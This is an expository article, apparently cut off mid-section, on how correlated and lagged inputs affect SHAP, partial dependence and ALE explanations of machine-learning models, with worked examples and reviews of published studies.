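# Reliability of SHAP and partial dependence explanations when inputs are correlated and time-lagged

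## What do SHAP and partial dependence compute?

SHAP and partial dependence plots explain the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input varies. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, breaks a single prediction into a sum of numbers, one for each input. Each number, called an attribution, is the amount that input contributed. Friedman (2001) proposed the plot in *Greedy function approximation* to help interpret the tree-based models he introduced in the same paper. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and based its arithmetic on game theorist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing joint winnings.

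SHAP and partial dependence both feed altered inputs to the model and record its predictions. This works well when the inputs vary independently, but they are often correlated, as a patient's weight is with waist measurement or today's temperature is with yesterday's. The explanation then depends on how the analyst fills in the inputs that the method treats as unknown, and on which of several equally accurate models training happened to produce.

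### A fitted model and its inputs

A fitted model is a function f that takes p inputs, x1 to xp (often called features), and returns a prediction. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this function from the learner, the algorithm that produces the function from a table of past cases. In the paper's example, the table has 270 patients and 13 inputs, such as age and resting blood pressure, and the model predicts the probability of heart disease.

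A linear regression is easy to explain because each input has its own coefficient. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, has no such coefficients, and a neural network has too many interacting weights to read in this way. Analysts therefore explain these models post hoc, studying how the output responds to the inputs without changing the model. Partial dependence gives a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP gives a local explanation, which describes one prediction, though analysts often average its results into a global measure.

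One small model will do for most of what follows:

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2

Suppose the data consist of four equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each input then has a mean of zero, and the inputs are independent because knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The product x1·x2 is an interaction, meaning the effect of x1 on the prediction depends on x2.

### Partial dependence

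To compute the partial dependence of x1, the analyst picks a value a, overwrites x1 with a in every row of the data and leaves the other columns alone. The model then makes a prediction for each altered row, and the average of these predictions is the height of the curve at a. Repeating this over a grid of values traces the whole curve. As a formula:

PD1(a) = E[f(a, X2, …, Xp)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(a, x2, …, xp), summed over the n rows of data

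The capital letters stand for random values of the other inputs, and E for the average over them.

In the example, with x1 set to 1, the four rows give predictions of 3, 1, 3 and 1, which average 2. With x1 set to −1, the predictions average −2. The partial dependence of x1 is the straight line 2·x1.

The curve for x2 is flat at zero, although x2 changes the prediction in every row. A higher x2 raises the prediction where x1 is positive and lowers it by the same amount where x1 is negative, and the average cancels the two. Friedman noted that the curve describes an input's role completely when f is a sum of one part that depends on that input and another that depends on the rest, or a product of two such parts. The example is a product, x1·(2 + x2), but the factor x1 has a mean of zero, which makes the curve for x2 zero everywhere. One remedy is to plot the lines for individual rows before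 averaging them, which Wright and colleagues call an individual conditional expectation plot. For x1, these lines have slopes of 3 and 1, and the PDP shows only their mean slope of 2.

Friedman also considered averaging the model's predictions only over rows where x1 is close to a, instead of overwriting x1 in every row. He preferred overwriting because the alternative mixes the effect of x1 with the effects of other variables that tend to change with it. Computing SHAP values involves the same choice.

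### The Shapley value, and why it needs a value function

Shapley's problem was how to divide a joint payoff among players who cooperate. Write v(S) for the payoff that a group S of players, a coalition, can earn without the others. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the rise in the payoff at the moment of arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

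φ(j) = Σ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that leave out j

Here |S| is the size of the coalition and p is the number of players. The factorial fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. v(S) should then be the prediction when only the inputs in S are available. But f needs all p inputs to return a prediction, so someone has to choose a rule for what it predicts from only some of them. That rule is the value function. Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe, require training a separate model for every subset of the inputs. SHAP keeps the one fitted model, fills in the missing inputs with many plausible values and averages the predictions.

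What counts as plausible is where the two main versions part. Let xS be the known values at the point to be explained, and XR the remaining inputs, treated as random:

Marginal value function: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]

Conditional value function: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR) | XS = xS]

Marginal SHAP, which many papers call interventional SHAP, draws the missing inputs from the data without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them from values that are likely given the known ones. If a patient weighs 120 kilograms and his waist measurement is missing, marginal SHAP draws the measurement from all patients, while conditional SHAP draws it from heavy patients.

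Both value functions equal the average prediction E[f(X)] when no inputs are known and f(x) when all inputs are known. Both sets of attributions therefore add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], and the choice of value function only affects how SHAP splits that total among the inputs. The split is the same if the inputs are independent but usually differs if they are dependent, and researchers still dispute which version to prefer in that case.

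Lundberg and Lee justified using Shapley's formula by proving that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. The theorem takes the value function as given, so it does not prove that SHAP is the one right way to explain a prediction, although it is sometimes read that way. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of value function, which the theorem leaves open, is the most consequential one.

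A chart labelled "SHAP" may show either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. To make it computable, they approximated this by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to the marginal version. KernelSHAP, their method for arbitrary models, is marginal by default, according to Sarpong and Commey. TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, offers more than one option, and its recent releases also default to the marginal version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026).

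Computing SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation because the formula uses every coalition of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 2²⁰ coalitions, or just over a million, for each prediction. KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of them and estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid listing the coalitions. A linear model needs no sampling because the marginal SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For example, an input with a coefficient of 3 and a value two units above its mean gets an attribution of 6.

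### The example worked through

At the point (1, 1), the model predicts 3. When neither input is known, the average prediction is 0. If only x1 = 1 is known, the prediction is 2 + x2, and x2 averages 0, so the coalition {x1} has the value 2. If only x2 = 1 is known, the prediction is 3·x1, which averages 0. When both are known, the value is 3.

If x1 comes first, it contributes 2 and x2 then adds 1. If x2 comes first, it contributes 0 and x1 then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 an attribution of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and x2 an attribution of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. These add up to 3, as they must. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree here because the inputs are independent.

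The value of the coalition {x1} equals the partial dependence of x1 at 1. In general, the marginal value function for a single known input equals that input's partial dependence at the observed value. Marginal SHAP and the PDP therefore overwrite data in the same way, so problems with one can be expected in the other. SHAP also uses the larger coalitions, which is why x2 gets credit for half of the interaction although its PDP is flat.

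The same calculation for all four rows gives:

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

To turn local attributions into a global ranking, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value:

importance of input j = (1/n) · Σ |φ(j)|, summed over the n rows of data

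In the table, the mean absolute SHAP value is 2 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, while the signed values in both columns average zero. The measure shows how far an input moves the model's predictions, not how much accuracy the model would lose without it. If a model has fitted noise in an input, that input can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and still be useless for predicting new cases.

### Two gradient methods

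Experiments on neural networks often use attributions that come from derivatives. Saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, is the gradient ∂f/∂xj: the rate at which the prediction changes when input j changes by a tiny amount. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages that gradient along a straight line from a reference input b, the baseline, to the actual input x, and multiplies it by the distance that input j covers on the way:

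IG(j) = (xj − bj) · ∫ ∂f(b + α·(x − b))/∂xj dα, with α running from 0 to 1

At (1, 1), the example model has gradients of 3 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 2.5 and 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0), the same as SHAP, but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Like the value function, the baseline defines what it means for an input to be absent.

### Correlation, lags and autocorrelation

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 there is no linear relation. Inputs with zero correlation can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways, so being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent.

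In time-series data, much of the correlation between inputs comes from autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and its own past values. A past value used as an input is called a lag. Lag 1 is the previous value, and lag 2 is the one before that. The autocorrelation at lag 1 is the correlation between each value and the one before it. Daily temperature, electricity demand and hospital admissions tend to have high autocorrelation at lag 1 because each day is usually much like the day before.

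Most learners expect a table with one row per case, and a forecaster can make one by shifting the series against itself. Suppose the noon temperature on six successive days was 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 16 degrees, and the model is to predict each day from the two days before it:

| Day | Target | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

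Six values give only four rows because days 1 and 2 lack a full history. Day 3's temperature of 13 degrees appears three times, as the target for day 3, as lag 1 for day 4 and as lag 2 for day 5. The two input columns are therefore nearly the same list, shifted by one row, and their correlation here is 0.96. Four rows from a warming week are weak evidence, but in a long stationary series the correlation between neighbouring lag columns is close to the autocorrelation at lag 1. Building inputs this way from a strongly autocorrelated series therefore produces strongly correlated inputs.

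The overwriting step in partial dependence ignores this. To find the height of the curve for lag 1 at 16 degrees, it sets lag 1 to 16 in the row for day 3 and leaves lag 2 at 10. That implies an overnight jump of six degrees in a series that never moved by more than two. A combination that rarely or never occurs in the data is called an off-support input.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A reliable explanation can mean one that is faithful to the fitted model, correct about the world, or unchanged when the model is retrained. Arguments about SHAP often go wrong because people switch between these meanings.

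*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses two examples to separate faithfulness from correctness. A loan applicant refused by a bank wants to know what to change. He needs an explanation of the bank's model, even if it is a bad one, because that model makes the decision. A cancer biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to know which genes govern the response to a drug. She needs an explanation of the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produced the data. An explanation that is faithful to the model can therefore fully answer the applicant's question but mislead the biologist.

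Drawing conclusions about the mechanism from the model requires a separate argument. Friedman cautioned from the start that his tools inform about the underlying relationship only to the extent that the fitted function resembles the true one. Even a close resemblance is not enough for causal claims. A model that predicts rain from a falling barometer may be accurate for years, but holding the needle up would not prevent rain. Sarpong and Commey observe that most attribution methods compute associations, and that interpreting them causally requires assumptions about the data-generating process that authors seldom state.

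An explanation is stable under refitting if it stays similar when the same kind of model is trained again with another random seed, data sample or setting. Neither user's question is directly about stability, but if the explanation changes with every refit, a reader who sees only one version cannot tell how much of it is due to chance. Wright and colleagues warn that single decision trees fitted to different random samples of the same data can differ greatly, and Chen and colleagues note that many different models may represent one data-generating process equally well.

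An explanation can be faithful to its model, or stable across refits, without matching the true mechanism, as a case with two identical inputs shows. Let the true mechanism be y = 3·x1, where x1 averages zero, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1. One training run produces f = 3·x1 and another produces g = 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. The two models make the same prediction for every row that can occur, so no accuracy test on such data can distinguish them. At the point (1, 1), marginal SHAP attributes 3 to x1 and 0 to x2 for f, and 1.5 to each for g. Both explanations are faithful to their models, but only the one for f matches the mechanism, and the attributions change when a refit produces the other model. If every run produced g, the attributions would be stable but would still credit x2, which has no role in the mechanism.

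## What does a partial dependence plot show when inputs are correlated?

Computing a partial dependence plot (PDP) requires overwriting x1 in every row. When x1 is correlated with the other inputs, this produces many input combinations outside the data distribution. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Overwriting pregnancy status regardless of gender makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

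Physical measurements can also be combined in impossible ways. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) examines models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum, the signal measured at many wavelengths. A very high reading at 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 would also be high. Raising only the 4.3 reading therefore gives a spectrum that no atmosphere produces.

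Training fits a model to the rows in the data and does not directly constrain its predictions elsewhere. The height of a PDP, like a marginal SHAP value, can therefore depend largely on predictions never checked against data.

### An example with a correlation of 0.95

Take the fitted model

f(x1, x2) = x1 + (x1 − x2)²

and let both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.95. The difference x1 − x2 then has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the squared term averages 0.1 in the data and nearly all the variation in the predictions comes from the first term. The partial dependence of x1 is

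PD1(a) = a + E[(a − X2)²] = a + a² + 1

This curve rises by 6 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, with 2 coming from the first term and 4 from the squared term. Among cases where x1 is actually 2, x2 averages 1.9, and 95% of its values lie between about 1.3 and 2.5. The PDP instead sets x1 to 2 in every row and keeps each row's x2, but only 9% of those x2 values fall in that range. A typical resulting row is (2, 0), where the squared term equals 4, forty times its average in the data.

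The mean prediction among real cases with x1 = a is a + 0.0025·a² + 0.0975, which rises by only 2.01 over the same range.

A simpler model, g = x1 + 0.1, explains 98% of the variance in f's predictions on such data. With ordinary noise in the target, an accuracy test could easily fail to distinguish the two models. Yet the PDP rises by 2 for g and by 6 for f, and the whole difference comes from regions with almost no data.

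Whether 6 is wrong depends on the question. An engineer who can raise x1 while holding x2 fixed may want to know what f predicts in that case, and the PDP shows this correctly. But she can't tell from the plot whether f is reliable at those settings. Someone who reads the same curve as a description of how predictions vary across actual cases will overstate the effect of x1 by a factor of about three.

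### Additive models are exempt

Guides for practitioners often rule the plot out altogether. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), for instance, advises against PDPs whenever inputs are highly correlated, on the ground that the method assumes independence. This is too broad. Suppose the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one input each:

f(x) = h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hp(xp)

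Overwriting x1 with a changes only the first term. The other terms keep their observed values, and their average is the same at every a, so PD1(a) = h1(a) + constant. The curve therefore has exactly the shape of h1, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Linear regression is a special case, and Hooker and Mentch prove that the PDP of an input in a least-squares regression is a straight line with that input's coefficient as its slope. Correlation can still make the coefficient hard to estimate, but the plot correctly shows the fitted value.

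Correlation therefore makes a partial dependence plot misleading only if the fitted function contains an interaction. In the example, the interaction is the −2·x1·x2 term from expanding the square. A fitted function can contain an interaction because the data-generating process has one, or because a flexible model extrapolates badly from data without one.

### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

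Hooker and Mentch study bad extrapolation with a target that equals x1 plus a little noise, so x2 is irrelevant. They draw 200 points with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, fit a random forest, and repeat this 100 times. Near the data, the forest's predictions depend almost only on x1, but away from the data they begin to depend on x2 as well.

This happens because each tree predicts the average target within a rectangular region called a leaf. Every leaf must contain some training points, so a leaf that covers the empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low has to stretch either up to the points where both inputs are high or across to those where both are low. Some trees therefore predict a high value in the corner and others predict a low one. The forest averages these predictions, which makes x2 look influential.

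Neural networks fail less predictably. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data with correlated inputs, predictions varied much more between networks away from the training data than near it. The PDP for any single network may therefore bend up, bend down or happen to be right.

An accurate model can still produce an inaccurate PDP. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows this with the additive target x1 + x2² and 200 points that lie close to the line x2 = x1. A regression tree with 100 leaves gave a PDP for x1 that was far too high at small values of x1, because the tree overestimated the target in the empty corner where x1 is low and x2 is high. Apley then added noise to the target and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation,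 close to the theoretical limit of about 97.2% set by the noise. On many of the 50 datasets, the PDPs were still too inaccurate to be of much use.

Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch also examined permutation importance, which shuffles one column and records how much accuracy the model loses. It depends on off-support inputs for the same reason as the PDP. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above others with larger true coefficients. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak, but reduced it more slowly when the correlation was strong. In a related simulation with a correlation of 0.9, linear models ranked the inputs correctly. Hooker and Mentch later revised the paper, with Zhou as third author, under the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

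*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports that marginal permutation and Shapley measures rank inputs much as a measure that avoids inputs outside the support of the data does, provided the fitted model extrapolates reasonably well. The rankings diverge when the model extrapolates poorly.

### Why not average over real cases?

Friedman rejected the alternative of averaging predictions over only the cases where x1 is actually close to a. That method needs no extrapolation, but the resulting curve, which Apley calls an M plot, mixes the effect of x1 with the effects of inputs correlated with it.

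The error is easiest to see with an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose f = x1, and x2 is again correlated with x1 at 0.95. Cases with x2 = b have an average x1 of 0.95·b, so the M plot of x2 rises by 1.9 between 0 and 2, although changing x2 never changes a prediction. In regression, statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. In Apley's tree example, the M plots of the two inputs were nearly identical, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola.

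Hooker and Mentch warn against cutting each row's individual conditional expectation (ICE) line to the range that the data support and averaging what is left. The average then covers different rows at different values of x1, and because these rows also differ in x2, the curve also reflects the effect of x2.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The journal version of his paper appeared in 2020 with Jingyu Zhu as co-author. To compute the ALE curve of x1, the analyst proceeds as follows:

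1. Cut the range of x1 into K intervals with edges z0 < z1 < … < zK, usually so that each holds about the same number of rows.
2. For every row in an interval, predict twice, with x1 moved to the upper edge and to the lower edge while the other inputs keep their observed values. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the left-most interval to the one that contains x.
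5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

As a formula, where n(k) is the number of rows in interval k and k(x) is the interval that contains x:

ALE1(x) = Σ (1/n(k)) · Σ [f(z(k), xi,rest) − f(z(k−1), xi,rest)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals from 1 to k(x) and the inner one over the rows i in interval k.

In the earlier example, the rows (1.1, 0.8) and (1.1, 1.3) both have x1 between 1.0 and 1.2. As x1 moves from 1.0 to 1.2, f rises from 1.04 to 1.36 for the first row and from 1.09 to 1.21 for the second, an average increase of 0.22. The PDP rises by 0.64 over the same interval because it also averages over rows where x2 is far from 1.

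With very narrow intervals, the average change becomes the average slope of f among real cases. That slope is 1 + 2·(x1 − x2), and it averages 1 + 0.1·x1 because x2 averages 0.95·x1. Adding up the slopes from 0 to 2 gives 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. The three methods compare as follows:

| Rise of the curve between 0 and 2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 6 | 4 |
| Mean prediction among real cases | 2.01 | 1.91 |
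| ALE | 2.2 | 0.2 |

ALE avoids the error of the M plot because each difference is between two predictions for the same row, with only the plotted input changed. When x1 is plotted for a model such as x1 + x2², the x2² term is the same in both predictions and cancels. ALE therefore recovers the shape of each function in an additive model exactly, as the PDP does, and its plot is flat for an input the model doesn't use. ALE needs two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP needs one per row for each grid point, so a PDP with 50 grid points needs 25 times as many predictions.

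ALE can also mislead when inputs both interact and correlate. Let f = x1·x2, with the same correlation of 0.95. The PDP of x1 is flat, and the ALE curve is the parabola 0.475·(x1² − 1). (Apley's 2016 text omits a factor of one half that his definition implies.) Nearly all cases with x1 = 0 have an x2 between −0.6 and 0.6, so raising x1 to 2 changes their predictions by anything from −1.2 to 1.2. The ALE curve rises by 1.9 over the same range because its slope near 2 comes from other cases, whose x2 is about 1.9. This rise is easy to mistake for the effect of raising x1 from 0 to 2 in a given case. Apley considers it unclear whether the flat line or the parabola is more meaningful here, and recommends plotting the two inputs jointly when interactions are strong.

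The intervals at the ends of the range can also be too wide. With 20 equally filled intervals and a standard normal input, the last one runs from 1.64 to the largest value in the data, which is usually above 3 in a sample of 2,000. Moving the row (1.7, 1.6) to the upper edge produces a combination as far off-support as those that distort the PDP. Narrower intervals reduce the problem, but each contains fewer rows, so the averages are noisier. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also trace the flaws of shuffling to extrapolation and, in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricted designs for ALE plots as one of three remedies.

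### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

The examples so far use two inputs and known functions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measure how much the choice of method matters on real data. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For each new case, they read the height of each input's curve at that input's value, add the heights and a constant, and compare the total with the model's prediction. Their score is R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the rebuilt ones reproduce. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative score is worse than that.

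They prove that when the inputs are independent, the sum of the PDPs is the best additive summary of the model:

f_add(x) = E[f(X)] + Σ (PDj(xj) − E[f(X)]), summed over the inputs j

When inputs are independent, the sum of their partial dependence curves, plus a suitable constant, approximates the model f with the smallest mean squared error of any sum of one-input functions. This is because each curve then equals the mean prediction among real cases with the same value of that input. Subtracting the sum from f leaves only interactions, which average zero at every value of each input, so adding another one-input function cannot reduce the error.

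The model x1 + (x1 − x2)² illustrates the theorem and its limit. When x1 and x2 are independent, the summed PDPs have an R² of 0.56, and no additive function does better. At a correlation of 0.95, their R² is −6.5, while the additive function x1 + 0.1 has an R² of 0.98 and the summed ALE curves have 0.96.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, each with 270 to 8,192 rows, and 9 synthetic designs with 8 inputs each. Five of the synthetic designs have independent inputs and differ in the strength of their interactions, while the other four have correlated inputs. On each dataset they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which predict from a case's similarity to selected training cases). They repeated everything over 20 random splits into training and test data.

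On the real datasets, the summed PDPs scored 0.702 on average, ALE 0.713 and SHAP 0.798. SHAP scored higher than the PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets, while the gap between PDP and ALE was too small to distinguish from chance. On the five synthetic designs with independent inputs, SHAP scored lower than the PDP every time, by an average of 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that SHAP does better only where inputs are dependent. The theorem explains why SHAP can't do better when inputs are independent, but real datasets differ from synthetic ones in more ways than dependence. Comparing SHAP with the PDP as correlation rises within the synthetic designs would be a cleaner test, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

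Most of SHAP's lead comes from the scale of the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer let a regression stretch or shrink each curve by a constant before adding them up, the PDP's score rose to 0.805 and SHAP's to 0.823, which cut the lead from 0.096 to 0.018. The PDPs had roughly the right shapes but the wrong scale. The lead also nearly vanishes in the classification tasks when the rebuilt predictions are compared with the real outcomes. SHAP's area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.895 and the PDP's was 0.890, against 0.917 for the models themselves.

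#### The smoothing step

Selbæk and Hammer turn SHAP's attributions for single cases into a curve by sorting the cases into 20 bins of input value, averaging the attributions in each bin and joining the averages with straight lines. This smoothing averages over real cases only, which could favour SHAP when inputs are dependent.

As a control, they applied the same binning to the model's predictions, without any explanation method, which amounts to an M plot. After rescaling by regression, the control scored 0.781, below the PDP, ALE and SHAP, and they infer that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions. The control rules out binning alone as the source of the result, but it doesn't show how much binning adds when attributions are averaged. It also covers only the rescaled comparison, where SHAP's lead is small.

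In the two-input example, binning the SHAP values explains why the smoothed SHAP curves score 0.96 and the PDPs score −6.5, although both methods query the model at the same off-support inputs. The marginal SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1² − x1·x2 − 0.05. When it is averaged over real cases, where x2 is about 0.95·x1, the x1² and x1·x2 terms almost cancel and leave x1 + 0.05·x1² − 0.05, which is exactly the ALE curve. A single SHAP attribution is not averaged in this way.

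#### The excluded dataset

Selbæk and Hammer left out one further real dataset, magic_telescope. On it, the summed PDPs of a support vector machine did far worse than a constant prediction, and this one result dominated every average that included it. They acknowledge that the exclusion removes the clearest real example of the failure their theory describes. The PDP's average of 0.702 therefore describes typical performance with the worst known case left out, and it does not guarantee similar performance on an analyst's single dataset.

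### Checking whether a plot rests on off-support inputs

The simplest way to check for extrapolation is to plot x1 against each input that correlates with it. With x1 on the vertical axis, a horizontal line at x1 = a marks the combinations that the PDP averages over at that point. Where most of the line crosses empty space, the curve depends on extrapolation. For a more precise check, the analyst can set x1 to a in every row and calculate the share of these altered rows that lie about as close to a real row as real rows lie to one another. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the share of altered rows with a plausible x2 falls from 46% at x1 = 0 to 31% at x1 = 1 and 9% at x1 = 2. This calculation can include all inputs at once, so it can detect unrealistic combinations of three or more inputs that pairwise plots can miss, but distances become less informative as the number of inputs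 grows.

ICE lines help the analyst judge whether the extrapolation matters. Hooker and Mentch draw each line solid where the data support it and dotted elsewhere. For a row with x2 = 0 in the example, the line for x1 would be solid only between about −0.6 and 0.6. They could calculate where each line should be solid because they had generated the data. With real data, the analyst has to estimate the range of x1 given the other inputs. If the lines are parallel throughout, the model is additive in x1 and the PDP has the right shape, no matter how many altered rows fall outside the data's support. If the lines are parallel where solid but spread apart where dotted, the PDP's average depends on extrapolation.

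Plotting the ALE curve over the PDP is quick and doesn't require estimating the data's distribution. Close agreement between the curves is reassuring. A large gap, such as 2.2 versus 6, should be investigated, but it doesn't by itself show that the PDP is wrong. The curves also differ for x1·x2, where each describes the model correctly by its own definition.

An analyst can check the whole set of plots with Selbæk and Hammer's regression step. If the inputs are independent, rescaling the PDPs can't improve the rebuilt predictions in a large sample, so a clear improvement on test data is a sign of dependence. In their synthetic designs with independent inputs, the gain stayed within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model families but was −1.5% to −4.1% for random forests, so the analyst needs to know what gain is normal for a given type of model before interpreting it. At a correlation of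 0.85, the gain reached 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but only 7% for boosted trees and 4% for random forests. They suggest, but didn't test, that trees are less affected because a tree can't predict a value outside the range of its leaf averages, while smooth models can predict values far outside it.

*TRIP* (2025) is a formal test designed to detect permutation importance scores that extrapolation has made unreliable. In such cases, shuffling a column freely should reduce the model's accuracy considerably more than shuffling it in a way that preserves its relationship with the other inputs. If the test flags an input, that is a reason to distrust the input's PDP, but the test doesn't show which part of the curve is unreliable. The count of supported rows is more useful for that, because the analyst can print it beneath the curve and shade or cut off the stretch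 where the share of supported rows is low.

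## How does SHAP divide credit between correlated inputs?

The smallest useful test case is a model that uses only one of two correlated inputs:

f(x1, x2) = x1

Suppose both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1). The model predicts 1 and its average prediction is 0, so the two attributions must add up to 1. Marginal SHAP attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, while conditional SHAP attributes 0.55 to x1 and 0.45 to x2.

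The whole difference comes from one of the four coalitions:

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

When only x2 = 1 is known, marginal SHAP draws x1 from all cases, where it averages 0, while conditional SHAP draws x1 only from cases with x2 = 1, where it averages 0.9.

In the marginal version, x1 therefore adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing. In the conditional version, if x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it adds 0.9 and x1 adds the remaining 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, x1 gets (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and x2 gets (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45.

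For any other case, the conditional attributions are x1 − 0.45·x2 for the first input and 0.45·x2 for the second. At (0.2, 1) the prediction is 0.2, slightly above average, but x1 gets −0.25 and x2 gets 0.45. Although the model simply returns x1, the attribution to x1 is negative because it reflects how learning x1 changes the expected prediction. Someone who knows that x2 is 1 expects a prediction of 0.9, and learning that x1 is 0.2 lowers that expectation by 0.7.

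Marginal SHAP measures how the function's output changes when someone sets an input, while conditional SHAP measures how much the best guess of the output changes when someone learns an input's value. Gnasso therefore treats the two versions as estimates of different quantities and holds that neither is always preferable. Many researchers have nevertheless argued over which version should be the standard.

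### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treated attribution as a causal question about the function. Two of them restate the argument in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023). On their view, a coalition's value should measure the effect of setting its inputs to the given values. Averaging over cases that happen to have those values does not measure this effect, because those cases also differ from other cases in their remaining inputs.

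The argument distinguishes a real-world quantity from the number the model receives. Heavier patients tend to have larger waists, but typing a higher weight into a form doesn't change the waist field. The model receives only the numbers in the form, and fixing one doesn't affect the others, so the missing values should be drawn from their ordinary distribution, as in marginal SHAP.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, objected that conditional SHAP can credit an input that the model ignores, as it credits x2 with 0.45 above. Conditional SHAP still satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, under which a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, because x2 raises the value from 0 to 0.9 when it is added first. The disagreement is over whether "adds nothing" should refer to the function or to what one can infer about its output, which Shapley's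 theorem doesn't determine.

The choice matters in an audit where, for example, x1 is an applicant's income and x2 records whether they belong to a protected group. An auditor who takes an attribution of 0.45 to mean that the model uses group membership would make a false accusation. But an attribution of 0 could also mislead, because incomes differ between the groups and so the model's predictions do too.

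Taufiq and colleagues contrast the argument above with work by Heskes and colleagues (2020), who want a further version of SHAP in which attributions also reflect causal links between the real quantities. In the example, if x1 causes x2, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 at its average of 0, and the attributions are (1, 0). If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 moves x1 to an average of 0.9, and the attributions are (0.55, 0.45). The correlation is 0.9 in both cases, so the data on the two inputs can't be used to tell which attributions apply.

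### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed estimators for conditional SHAP because they considered marginal SHAP misleading when inputs are strongly dependent. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) repeat the case in *shapr*, a paper on the software that grew out of this work. They object that marginal SHAP evaluates the model at implausible input combinations that training never covered, where its output has little practical relevance. Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley-based explainability on the data manifold*, also argued for evaluating the model only at combinations consistent with the data.

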